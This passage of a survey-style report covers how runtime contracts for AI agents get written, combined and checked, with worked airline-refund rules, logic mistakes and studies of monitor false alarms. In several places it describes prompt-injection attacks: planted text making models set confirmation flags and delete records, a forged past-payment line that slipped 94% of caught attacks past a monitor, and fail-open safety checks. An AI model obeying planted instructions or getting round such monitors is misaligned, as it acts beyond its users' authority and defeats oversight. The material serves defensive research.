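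The airline loses money when a loose refund rule allows improper payments. If the rule is strict, the airline loses goodwill and gets more phone calls, but it also keeps any refund that a customer was owed and gave up on. It therefore has less reason to look for wrongly blocked refunds than for improper payments.

### Users

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that the narrowest sufficient set of permissions depends on the task, so nobody can know it before the user states the task. In a worked example from *The Missing Layer* (2026), the contract for a travel-booking agent keeps total charges within the user's budget, requires confirmation within 60 seconds for payments above the user's threshold, and removes names and passport numbers from search queries. A developer can write all of this contract except the budget and the payment threshold, which come from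 the user.

Few users could write the rest, and Hong and colleagues consider it impractical to ask them for a formal policy with every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) says personal security experts would ideally write a policy for each situation. Since that is also impractical, the paper has software generate the policy for each task and ordinary code enforce it.

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. End users are meant to write the rules in four of the products' rule mechanisms, but in none of the 13 papers on policy-writing. By the survey's own account, code enforces two of these four mechanisms, a list of blocked commands and a set of session permissions. So Wang, Li and Tian are a little too bleak when they conclude that users' rules end up as plain text which the agent's own model is trusted to follow. But those two mechanisms can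 express only simple limits on tools and commands.

A user's interests also depend on whose agent it is. Someone with a personal assistant is harmed by its mistakes. A customer using an airline's agent gains from a loose refund rule, so the airline can let her narrow the agent's authority but shouldn't let her widen it.

### The model

A language model can read the tool definitions, the airline's policy and the customer's message, and no other candidate normally has all three. The objection to making it the sole author is more about authority than skill. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) design a system in which companies exchange trade documents under machine-checked agreements. An agent in that system may draft a policy, but only a human approver can put it into force.

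Their first reason is that an agent has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it to a contract. The second is that an attacker may have planted an instruction in the material the agent reads while drafting, even in the name of a database column. That attacker may be the party whose agents the policy is meant to restrain.

Human approval reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to an agreement, and 75 of them changed what it permitted or required. Six of those 75 changed only the sensitivity class of a data field, so an automatic check that compared policy texts passed them all. At the airline, changing a fare from "non-refundable" to "refundable" in a price table would likewise change the refund rule without changing its text, which makes whoever maintains that table one of the rule's authors. Lee and Lee estimate that review would need one approver for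 every 20 to 138 participating companies.

Some tool developers give the model a smaller amount of authority without much thought. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 9% of destructive tools run if the model itself sets a confirmation argument. They tested this by planting an instruction to delete a record. In 127 of 169 attempts, the model set the argument and the record was deleted, although the planted text had not mentioned the argument.

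### When several contracts apply

Since no party can write the whole contract, a monitor may have to apply several at once. The simplest method is to let a prohibition override a permission. If each contract returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", in order of strictness, the combined verdict is the strictest one:

D(call) = max(D_provider(call), D_airline(call), D_customer(call))

Suppose the payments company allows any positive amount, the airline denies a second refund, and the customer wants to approve each payment. The agent must then ask before the first refund and can't make a second, even if the customer approves it. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, uses the same three verdicts. Its policy combines hard safety checks, limits for the current run, rules from the user or host, and defaults for each tool. The runtime rejects some operations before it evaluates ordinary rules, so that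 a broad permission can't override a narrow restriction.

Under this method, an additional contract can only reduce what the agent may do. A gap in one contract is harmless if another covers it, but an overly strict condition applies no matter who wrote it. If four contracts each independently blocked 2% of acceptable calls, together they would block 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of them.

The method also needs a default for calls that no contract mentions. AgentSpec lets them through. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which states its rules in the proof language Lean, has one configuration that requires an explicit grant for every effect of a call. A forgotten rule leaves a security gap under AgentSpec's default, but causes a false block under this LEANGUARD configuration.

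Some systems rank rules instead. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), if several approval policies match a tool, only the one with the highest priority applies. Because a policy can also approve automatically, a high-priority one could override another author's requirement for a human decision. This gives whoever assigns the priorities more power than the people who write the rules.

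Prohibitions never contradict each other, though together they may leave nothing permitted, but a duty can contradict a prohibition. For example, the airline might require a confirmation email after every refund, while the customer has forbidden the agent to give her address to the mail service. Once the refund has gone out, sending the email breaks the customer's contract and not sending it breaks the airline's, so taking the stricter verdict doesn't help. Someone has to notice the conflict before the refund, or decide in advance which rule takes priority.

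Contracts can also clash because a tool server has no way to check whether the platform has already asked the user for approval. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if destructive tools ran only when they had obtained the user's confirmation themselves. No call would go unapproved, but 71.0% of the tool and application pairs would end in a refusal, because most applications don't relay the server's question to the user. Across all 41 platforms, 14.4% of pairs would end in the refusal of a call the user had just approved. The researchers suggest a standard way for a platform to declare that it obtains approval.

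### How many rules a domain needs

A policy has to be written in checkable words before anyone can formalise it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% had no stated policy, and another 24% had only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" with no definition of unsafe. Seven benchmarks, or 9%, had rules specific enough to verify. Five had rules for the agent as a whole, all for agents with a narrow job, and the other two had rules for individual tasks.

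The researchers considered writing policies for the 20 narrow-domain benchmarks that lacked them, but gave up because the tasks often contradicted each other. In a test based on sales records, one task expects the agent to refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a potential client is qualified, while another expects an answer to nearly the same question, so no rule fits both. Benchmarks reflect what researchers pay attention to, so companies may have better policies, but a company that has never settled such a case will face the same difficulty.

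Hong and colleagues then examined three policies sentence by sentence, leaving out sentences that were not requirements on the agent. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the *τ²-Bench* airline, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two customer numbers, but five, all medical, needed temporal logic or tracking where data came from.

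The other 33 mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", or a second model could apply the rule as originally worded. Choosing between them is a business decision, so a programmer can't settle it alone.

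The researchers hand-coded only 23 of the medical policy's 88 rules, which language models had written because the benchmark had no policy of its own. Of the 88 rules, 57 applied, and 34 of those were enforceable. Among the 11 enforceable rules the researchers didn't code, the benchmark already enforced one. The other ten, on matters such as the right dosage units for different drugs, needed a medical expert, and the team didn't have one. The list would have been much longer if the researchers had kept more than a small sample of the 5,138 candidate requirements from an automated hazard analysis.

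Writing a rule can require changing a tool. The airline's cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so no check on the call could compare the ticket's owner with the customer. Hong and colleagues added a customer number. They made similar additions to six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical ones. A company that rents its tools would have to ask the provider for each change or get the information from the trace. With these changes, the guardrails stopped every violation of the coded rules, as guaranteed by their design, and GPT-5 completed slightly more airline tasks with them (70%) than without (68%).

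Other teams have formalised the same customer-service policies. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses rules for the six airline tools that change data, and *NOMOS* (2026) uses hand-written rules to measure violations. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts the policy checks that the retail tools already contain.

| Source | Domain | What it counts | Number |
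|---|---|---|---|
| *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* | Airline | Rules that deny a call | 16 |
| *NOMOS* | Airline | Reference rules | 16 |
| He and colleagues | Airline | Formulas | 24 |
| Hong and colleagues | Airline | Enforceable requirements | 42 |
| *NOMOS* | Retail | Reference rules | 11 |
| *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* | Retail | Checks inside the tools | 32 |
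| He and colleagues | Retail | Formulas | 33 |
| *LEANGUARD* | Airline, retail and telecom | Rules, in 583 lines of Lean | 45 |
| He and colleagues | File, document and terminal tasks | Formulas | 41 |

The airline counts range from 16 to 42, although the policy is essentially the same. They differ partly because one formula may cover several sentences, and partly because some sets cover only calls that change data. A count is therefore a poor measure of how complete a contract is or how hard it was to write. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the retail rules depend on the state of an order, which is stored in a database, while airline rules can depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling.

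Hours would be a better measure of the work. He and colleagues report a few hours for each of their three sets, most of it spent reading the policy and checking a model's draft clause by clause. That is not long, but these were specialists working on finished policies for simulated companies. They had no real shop to ask what a rule meant, and sometimes only the shop would know. For example, the retail policy says that certain tools "can only be called once per order", but it does not say whether a failed attempt counts, as *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* points out.

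The work also grows with the number of tools. The 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* needed only 43 tools, but its second test used 199 reviewed tool contracts across seven domains. Afsar reports that the protocol's registry grew by about 195 servers a day in the summer of 2026. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count in which tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

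### Rules written once for every domain

A small set of rules that worked everywhere would save most of this labour. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The first is

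G ∀a. (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

where ONCE means "at some earlier step". The researchers ran no agents. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, the test suite for prompt injection, and sorted the tools into types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

In the recordings of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Banking was the extreme case, where a rule fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

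Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recorded traces. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user can't approve anything. None of its 68 tools records an approval, and the traces have no timestamps. "Approved" was therefore always false, and each rule in effect checked only whether the tool belonged to a risky type. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In banking, a payment may be part of an attack or the task the user requested, and the type of action doesn't show which.

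The rules should do better where customers can reply. In 52.5% of the recorded runs of *τ-bench*, whose policy requires confirmation, the customer explicitly gives permission before the agent changes anything. The recordings include no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many the rules would catch. Even with perfect records, a generic payment rule leaves its author less to write only because the user has to approve every payment. If ordinary banking tasks resembled AgentDojo's, a live version of the rule would interrupt about four in five of them.

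Reusable rules also need someone to classify the tools. The first version of the word list treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Those letters also occur in "slack", so the monitor mistook `invite_user_to_slack` for an approval and ignored every later risky action in the run. Another entry, "transaction", made it treat `get_most_recent_transactions`, which only reads data, as a payment. Before the researchers corrected these errors, the rules caught 61.6% of successful attacks and fired on 31.7% of harmless runs.

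The corrected list still misclassified seven of 54 tools that the researchers had labelled by hand. Using the hand labels raised detection to 79.9%, but it also raised false alarms to 43.9%. Providers could classify their own tools through the protocol's annotations, if they filled them in and applications could trust them, but none of the four annotations is for payments.

More specific rules raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that fires only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On its own, the general rule caught 79.2% of successful banking attacks and fired on 11 of 25 harmless runs. The new one caught 70.0% and fired on six. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from seven to five in 46 harmless office runs, and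 detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The payee rule had a weakness that only someone familiar with the tools would likely foresee. An attacker could plant one line that looked like a past payment and named the attacker's account. In a test on 403 attacks that the rule had caught, this trick got 94.0% of them past the monitor. The researchers then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came back from a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the trick without changing detection or false alarms.

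The six remaining false alarms were payments to people whose account numbers were not in the records the agent had read. The monitor cannot distinguish a first payment to a new landlord from a theft. Kekatos and colleagues propose requiring explicit confirmation of every new payee from the account holder, the only person who can tell the two apart.

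## Errors in contracts written by people

An author who knows a policy well can still turn it into a contract that gives wrong verdicts. A formula that captures the airline's refund rule is

G ∀b. (refund(b) → ONCE verified(owner(b)) ∧ ¬paid(b))

Here refund(b) means the agent requests a refund for booking b, verified(c) means customer c passes an identity check, and paid(b) means the payment system has recorded a refund for b. ONCE means "at some earlier step".

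### Faulty versions of the refund rule

Let M be the set of traces the airline means to allow, and C the set its contract allows. The contract is too weak if C contains a trace that is not in M, and too strong if M contains a trace that is not in C. It can be both. Every error in the table makes the contract too weak or too strong, but the errors have different causes and need different repairs. Customer 72 owns booking R481.

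| Error | Faulty version | Trace | Verdict on the last call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | G ∀b. (refund(b) → ONCE verified(owner(b))) | check of 72 succeeds; refund R481, paid; refund R481 | allows, should block |
| Condition too weak | G ∀b. (refund(b) → ONCE checked(owner(b)) ∧ ¬paid(b)) | check of 72 fails; refund R481 | allows, should block |
| Condition too strong | G ∀b. (refund(b) → PREV verified(owner(b)) ∧ ¬paid(b)) | check of 72 succeeds; cancel R481; refund R481 | blocks, should allow |
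| Wrong order | G ∀b. (refund(b) → F verified(owner(b)) ∧ ¬paid(b)) | look up R481; refund R481 | allows, should block |
| Wrong scope | ∀b. (refund(b) → ONCE verified(owner(b)) ∧ ¬paid(b)) | look up R481; refund R481 | allows, should block |
| Contradictory | the correct formula, plus G ∀b. (refund(b) → cancelled(b)) and G ∀b. (refund(b) → ¬cancelled(b)) | check of 72 succeeds; cancel R481; refund R481 | blocks, should allow |
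| Out of date | the correct formula, after the provider has renamed `issue_refund` to `create_refund` | look up R481; `create_refund` R481 | allows, should block |
| Wrong predicate | the correct formula, but paid(b) reads a field that changes only overnight | check of 72 succeeds; refund R481, paid; refund R481 | allows, should block |

The contract in the first row is missing a condition from the policy, the limit of one refund per booking. The second contract has a condition for every part of the policy, but checked(c) is true as soon as an identity check has run, even if the customer failed it. Comparing the contract with the policy phrase by phrase would reveal the first error but not the second. In the third row, PREV means "at the step just before", so an ordinary cancellation between the identity check and the refund blocks the refund.

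An error of order puts the right events in the wrong sequence. For example, a contract might use F, which refers to later steps, where it needs ONCE, which refers to earlier ones. The monitor then allows a refund without a prior identity check because the check could still follow. An error of scope applies the right condition to the wrong steps. Without G, a temporal formula describes only the first step of the trace. In the refund example, the agent is looking up a booking at that step, so the formula is true even if the agent later requests a refund without an identity check.

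Conditions contradict each other if the agent cannot do a permitted task without breaking one of them. Suppose the airline's accountants want refunds only for cancelled bookings, while its sales team wants the refund to come before the cancellation. Together the two conditions forbid every refund. But a trace with no refund satisfies both, so a program that only checks whether the formulas can be true together would find no conflict.

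A contract is out of date if it once matched what its writers meant but the policy, the tools or the data have since changed. After the renaming, refund(b) is never true, so the formula holds on every trace. The airline's manager would see a report with no violations, whether or not the agent had behaved well. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes the same effect in a rule that every request must get an acknowledgement. A system passes if a mistake in its model prevents requests from occurring.

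In the last row, the formula is right but the code that implements one of its predicates is wrong. In the replay study, for example, a keyword search counted "slack" as a sign of approval.

### Mistakes in temporal logic

Some of these slips are common even among people who know the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which includes the operators G, F, X and U. Two of the team had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

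The study ran in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which gave the team a list of likely misunderstandings. Later rounds tested for these misunderstandings in 57 students, 29 researchers (most of whom worked on formal methods) and 11 more students who reasoned aloud. The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

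Formalising a written policy means translating English into formulas, which was harder than the reverse for both students and researchers. Students in the later rounds got 47% of their answers wrong when translating English into formulas, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers got 15% wrong.

The most common mistake was the airline's error of scope. Every question drew at least one answer that lacked a necessary "always", and seven of the researchers' 58 formulas were missing an "always" or had one too many. Some people also assumed that whatever follows "and" or "implies" describes the next moment, but it describes the same one. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later ones also misread "until", thinking that x U y meant y might never happen. Someone who reads it that way would leave out the extra clause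 that the airline needs for conversations about lost luggage.

An extra operator can do as much damage as a missing one. A frequent wrong answer was (G red) U ¬red. The G requires red to stay on forever, so it can't go off later. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, though a trace in which red is off at the first step does satisfy it. The airline's counterpart, (G ¬refund) U verified, would forbid all refunds in any conversation that doesn't open with a successful identity check.

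A formula can also be true of everything. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, the task was to formalise a requirement on a car: at some time in the first 30 seconds, its speed must exceed 100 and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote

F[0,30] ((v > 100) → G[0,20] (v > 100))

where the brackets give the time limits in seconds. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the implication true. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is also above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. No journey can violate this requirement. The participant needed "and" in place of "if … then".

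These were short exercises, and the students could check only the syntax of their formulas, while a contract's author can test a formula on traces. In the second round, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers had not intended. Contract authors can often avoid temporal logic, since nearly all the enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues found needed only simple checks, though people still have to write those checks correctly.

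### False alarms from Java and Python rules

The best evidence on how hand-written conditions perform comes from ordinary software. Researchers have written many rules for calling a programming library's functions, such as "close a file after opening it". These rules resemble contracts on an agent's tools. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested such rules for the standard Java library. A longer version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues), repeated the test on a second group of programs.

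The 182 hand-written rules came from earlier work that formalised the sentences in the library's documentation about what programmers must or should do. A monitor checked the rules while the tests of 200 open-source projects ran. The researchers then studied the code behind 652 violations. Of these, 110 pointed to real bugs, 530 were false alarms, and the researchers could not settle the other 12. Excluding those 12, 82.8% were false alarms. Only 11 of the 182 rules led to any bug. In the second group, 18 larger and better maintained projects, about 86% of violations were false alarms.

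The 652 violations exclude those from 21 rules that Legunsen and colleagues set aside because the rules were faulty, could not reveal real bugs, or gave too little information to investigate. Those rules produced roughly 4,700 of the 5,263 violations in the projects' own tests. Two of them fired every time a program called a method of Java's `Enum` type.

Rules that are only slightly wrong can produce a high share of false alarms when real misuse is rare, as it was in these programs, which were already passing their tests. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is a real bug and that a rule wrongly flags one correct call in 200. The rule will raise about five false alarms for every bug, so about 83% of its alarms will be false. Likewise, when an agent seldom breaks the rules, most of the blocks may be false even if the contract misjudges very few calls.

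Recognising a false alarm takes time. The two main reviewers spent between four and 54 minutes on each violation. The whole process, including the bug reports, took more than 1,200 hours, but developers accepted 76 of the 95 bugs reported from the first group. Rules that software inferred from recorded runs did worse than the hand-written ones, with a false-alarm rate of 97.9%.

Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, present PyMOP, a monitor for Python with 73 hand-written rules. They found the rules by searching documentation for words such as "must" and "should". After running the tests of 1,463 projects, they inspected 240 distinct violations, spending up to an hour on each. They judged 121 to be real bugs and 103 (42.9%) to be false alarms, and found the other 16 too difficult to settle.

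This rate is only loosely comparable to the Java rate, which is about twice as high. The Java figure leaves out undecided cases, and the Python figure would be 46% if it did the same. Shen and colleagues also chose which violations to inspect. They counted 16 violations as real bugs even though programmers had committed ten of them on purpose, for instance to test how a program handles an error, and fixing the other six would have made no practical difference. Of the 93 reports they sent to developers, 37 concerned a single rule against searching a list where another data structure would be faster. Developers had confirmed or fixed 44 of the 93 and rejected 12.

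### What the false alarms had in common

In most of the researchers' examples, the rule required a particular step, but the program had already achieved the documentation's intended result in another way. The field's standard teaching example is a Java rule that requires a program to call `hasNext()`, which reports whether a collection has another item, before each call to `next()`, which fetches the item. Of its 157 violations, 150 were false alarms, typically because the program had just added an item to the list or had checked that the list was not empty.

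The airline would make the same mistake if its contract required the agent to call `verify_identity` even for customers who have already proved who they are by logging in to the airline's app. The policy requires the owner to be verified, and calling that tool is only one way to do it.

Sometimes the program took the required step but the monitor missed it. One rule requires programmers to flush a data stream, which writes out any data still waiting in it, before they read the result. It found 55 bugs in the first group of Java projects, more than any other rule, but it also raised 68 false alarms. In one project, another function had flushed the stream through a more general type that the rule did not cover. The researchers mistook this for a bug and reported it, and the project's developer corrected them. In Python, the monitor missed some file operations that other libraries performed.

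Other rules required a step even when it has no purpose. Python programmers should set a random generator's starting value if they want repeatable results, which some don't. A special-purpose network connection may not need a formal shutdown before the program closes it. A Java rule required a lock on shared data, but a developer replied that the code runs only during set-up, when the documentation already forbids using several threads at once.

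The people who wrote these rules understood logic and had read the documentation closely, but they lacked knowledge of the particular program that its developers could often supply in a sentence or two. The documentation was also a poor guide to which rules mattered. The rule writers had graded each Java rule as an error, a warning or a suggestion. In the first group of projects, the "error" rules had the highest share of false alarms of the three grades (91%), and in the second they had the lowest (80%).

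### Missing checks in 40 agents

Inspecting violations can't reveal a missing condition, because an unwritten condition never triggers a violation. To find one, researchers need a separate list of what the contract should contain. Weng and colleagues made such lists for the 496 places they studied. They found that 63% of the expected constraints were unmet and that only 5.3% of the places met every constraint on their list. In the agents they studied, the contract consists of prompts and of checks scattered through the code rather than a separate file, and AI assistants may have written some of these prompts and checks.

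The developers had usually thought of the right property, but for 39% of the expected constraints, their code checked only some values, conditions or paths. Another 15% had no corresponding check. For example, SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply in only one of the formats it accepts.

STORM, a program that writes research articles, has a faulty predicate for checking whether a user's topic is appropriate. The program has a model judge the topic and rejects it only if the reply begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case or refuses to answer, the program approves the topic.

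Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional check in which a model decides whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, the code allows the call. The function that runs the check can end in six ways, and five of them approve the call. Two later safeguards would stop the call if the check crashed, but the function catches the crash first and returns an ordinary approval.

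An analyst who has just read a program tends to expect only what the program already does. To avoid this, Weng and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the model call had to achieve, what its output was for and how much the output could acceptably vary. Every statement had to remain true even if the developers replaced the current prompt and checks.
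2. The second agent saw only this description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them. It kept a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would otherwise occur, if the constraint ruled out no acceptable output, and if the other constraints did not already cover it.
3. The third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the code enforced.
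4. The fourth agent compared the two lists and judged whether the code met each expected constraint fully, partly, in the wrong place or not at all, or allowed what the constraint forbids.

Models drafted the expected contracts, so the 63% could reflect how demanding the models were. To check the drafts, two of the researchers separately judged, without the code, whether each constraint was necessary and not too strict, and a third settled their disagreements. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1 and 0.60 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Kappa drops when nearly all items receive the same label, as happened here because the reviewers accepted most of the drafts. Their high agreement shows that the constraints looked sensible to people who read them, but not that people would have written the same list.

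The first agent read the code, so details of it could have leaked into the descriptions. That would have made the expected contracts resemble the existing checks and concealed gaps in those checks. The reviewers found such details in 48 descriptions, and excluding those descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

Weng and colleagues traced the consequences of all 1,697 gaps by hand and found no route to a security problem for 83% of them, often because the gap arose before the model replied or because a later check caught the bad value. An attacker or a model error could cause a security problem through the remaining 290, but the missing constraint would have stopped or limited the damage in only 114 of them (7% of all gaps). These 114 came from 60 separate weaknesses. The researchers triggered 38 of these weaknesses, and in every case a patch that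 enforced the missing constraint stopped the original exploit.

Unlike the 63% figure, those 38 weaknesses, spread over 19 of the 40 agents, don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a contract should contain. Most of the gaps counted in the 63% had no demonstrated effect on security. The 5.3% figure is even more sensitive to how many constraints are expected. If a place has four expected constraints and each is met 37% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be met only about 2% of the time.

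### Rules that were false when written

People sometimes write rules that describe the system they want rather than the one they have. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examines context files, the plain-text instructions that coding agents load at the start of each session. Some of these files limit which parts of a program may use which others, for example by forbidding business code from importing a certain library. The researchers turned 184 such rules from 115 projects into automatic checks and ran each one on the code as it stood when the developer wrote the rule.

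The program reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules on that day. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of these violations, or 18% of all the rules. For most of the other 18 rules, a language model had drafted a check that did not match what the rule meant. The true share is probably higher than 18%, because the reviewers also examined 40 rules that had seemed to hold and found the code broke five of them. Most of the 33 rules came from commits with no visible trace of an AI agent, so people probably wrote them.

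In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file, so the developers had written down a goal. One rule barred agents from importing a user-interface library because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 imports that broke this rule, and 74 were left by the end of the study. Another rule banned a library from business code that imported it in 107 places, and that number did not change. Statements of fact in the same files were much more reliable. Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 98% of the file and folder names were correct.

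Only four rules held at first and were violated later, which suggests checking a rule against the existing system on the day someone writes it. The researchers could follow the typical context file for only 67 days, so the result doesn't show that contracts continue to hold over longer periods.

No program enforced most of these rules, so a false one could stay in place without anyone noticing. With a runtime contract, the airline would notice quickly. Suppose it requires every refund to go through a new identity service, but customers who booked before March have no record there. The contract would block all their refunds from the first day. Ghimire and Damian advise authors to state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The airline could exempt bookings made before March and have staff verify those customers by phone, but someone would have to remove the exemption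 once the last of those bookings had been flown or refunded.

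## Contracts drafted by language models

The researchers who wrote the Java rules knew logic but not every program, and the airline's managers know their refund policy but probably not temporal logic. A language model can draft the contract from the policy and the tool definitions, in whatever notation the monitor needs. People then have to find and correct the draft's errors, as He et al. did with a model's draft of their formulas.

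### From policy text to enforced rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a complete drafting procedure. All three work at Sondera, a company that publishes software for enforcing such rules. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding whether to permit a request. At the airline, the procedure would have six steps:

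1. A developer gathers the agent's instructions, the refund policy and the definitions of the four tools.
2. An ordinary program converts the tool definitions into a schema, a list of every action and data field that a rule may mention.
3. A language model drafts the rules from all this material. Mondl and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.
4. Cedar's own software checks the draft. It rejects syntax errors and fields missing from the schema, and it flags rules that conflict or can never have any effect. The model sees the error messages and can retry up to three times.
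5. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the original text, and a further call to the same model reviews that judgement. The criticism goes back to the drafting model.
6. A separate program enforces the finished rules. If it crashes, the agent's action does not go ahead.

None of these steps requires a person's approval. Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because security engineers can read and audit its rules. The natural time for a manager at the airline to review them is just before they take effect. Some other systems also use recorded runs, or people's past decisions on agents' permission requests, as input.

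The checks in steps 4 and 5 find different errors. Cedar's software rejects a draft that calls the refund tool `refund` instead of `issue_refund`. But it accepts a draft that requires an identity check without requiring the verified person to own the booking, because the rule is well formed. Only a human reader or the judge, which is another language model, could detect the missing condition.

Many of the well-formed translations that language models produce have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into PDDL, a planning language, had the right meaning. PDDL describes each action by what must be true before it and what changes afterwards, so a PDDL file resembles a set of tool contracts.

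The figure is a weak guide to other tasks. Dantas and colleagues used the GRADE system to rate the certainty of the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. Seven got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Each of the seven depends on one or two studies in a narrow domain. One person did the original screening for the review. When three of the team repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed on 11 eligible papers that the review had left out, ten of which had been available at the time of the first search.

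### Drafting once or for every task

The airline could draft its contract once, when it installs the agent, and revise it when the policy or the tools change. A manager could read the whole contract before it took effect. But this contract can include only conditions that apply to every customer.

A contract for a single conversation can also use the customer's request. If she asks for a refund on booking R481, the contract can limit the agent to that booking. Suppose she also owns R502, and her booking record contains a planted instruction to refund that one too. The general contract would allow the second refund because she is the verified owner, but the contract for this conversation would block it.

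*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts of this kind. Its software stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as database tables, and a policy states which records a value may come from. In one shopping task, the user wants to reorder a T-shirt, and the policy requires the product number in the agent's call to match a T-shirt in the user's order history. If the agent follows an advertisement in an email that tells it to buy diet pills as well, the software blocks the call because that product number has no match in the history.

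Claude Opus 4.8 drafted these policies from the agent's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and a description of the policy language. The researchers first corrected its policies for ten tasks by hand. They then used 6 to 12 examples for each benchmark to guide the drafts for the remaining tasks. They say they checked the results against the benchmark's requirements, but they don't report how many drafts needed changes.

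A service with real customers could not check every draft. If the airline had 10,000 conversations a month and a reviewer spent two minutes on each contract, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month. A mistake in a contract for one conversation does less damage than a mistake in a general contract, which affects every customer until someone corrects it. But nobody is likely to find the mistake in the single-conversation contract, while one careful review may be enough to correct the general one.

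### How well model-written rules worked

Three other teams tested rules that a model had drafted for a whole class of tasks. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentSpec, had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules and the code for their predicates. For the code and robot agents, they gave o1 three developer-written rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the remaining cases. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop policy into Agent-C's language, then used the translation to control an agent running on the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

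*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses rules to respond to accidents. Each rule names a tool, describes a harmful outcome in plain English and gives instructions for undoing it. After every call to that tool, the agent's own model checks whether the harm has occurred. GPT-5 wrote the rules from three developer-written examples and a sample of risky tasks, and the agents also ran on GPT-5.

| System and drafting model | Forbidden or harmful behaviour | Acceptable behaviour | Human correction |
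|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, o1 | Caught 87% of risky programs and 96% of hazardous robot tasks; prevented violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios | Ambiguous figure of 71% for the robot | None described |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No violations in ordinary shop tasks; no test with forbidden requests | Agent completed 42% of tasks, the same as with hand-written rules | None described |
| AIR, GPT-5 | Detected 85% of incidents with a code agent, 96% with a robot and 89% with a browser agent | No test of these rules on safe tasks | None |
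| Environment Steering, Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful attacks fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14% across four benchmarks | Average task success rose by up to 12.7 percentage points | Ten tasks corrected by hand for the examples; other drafts checked |

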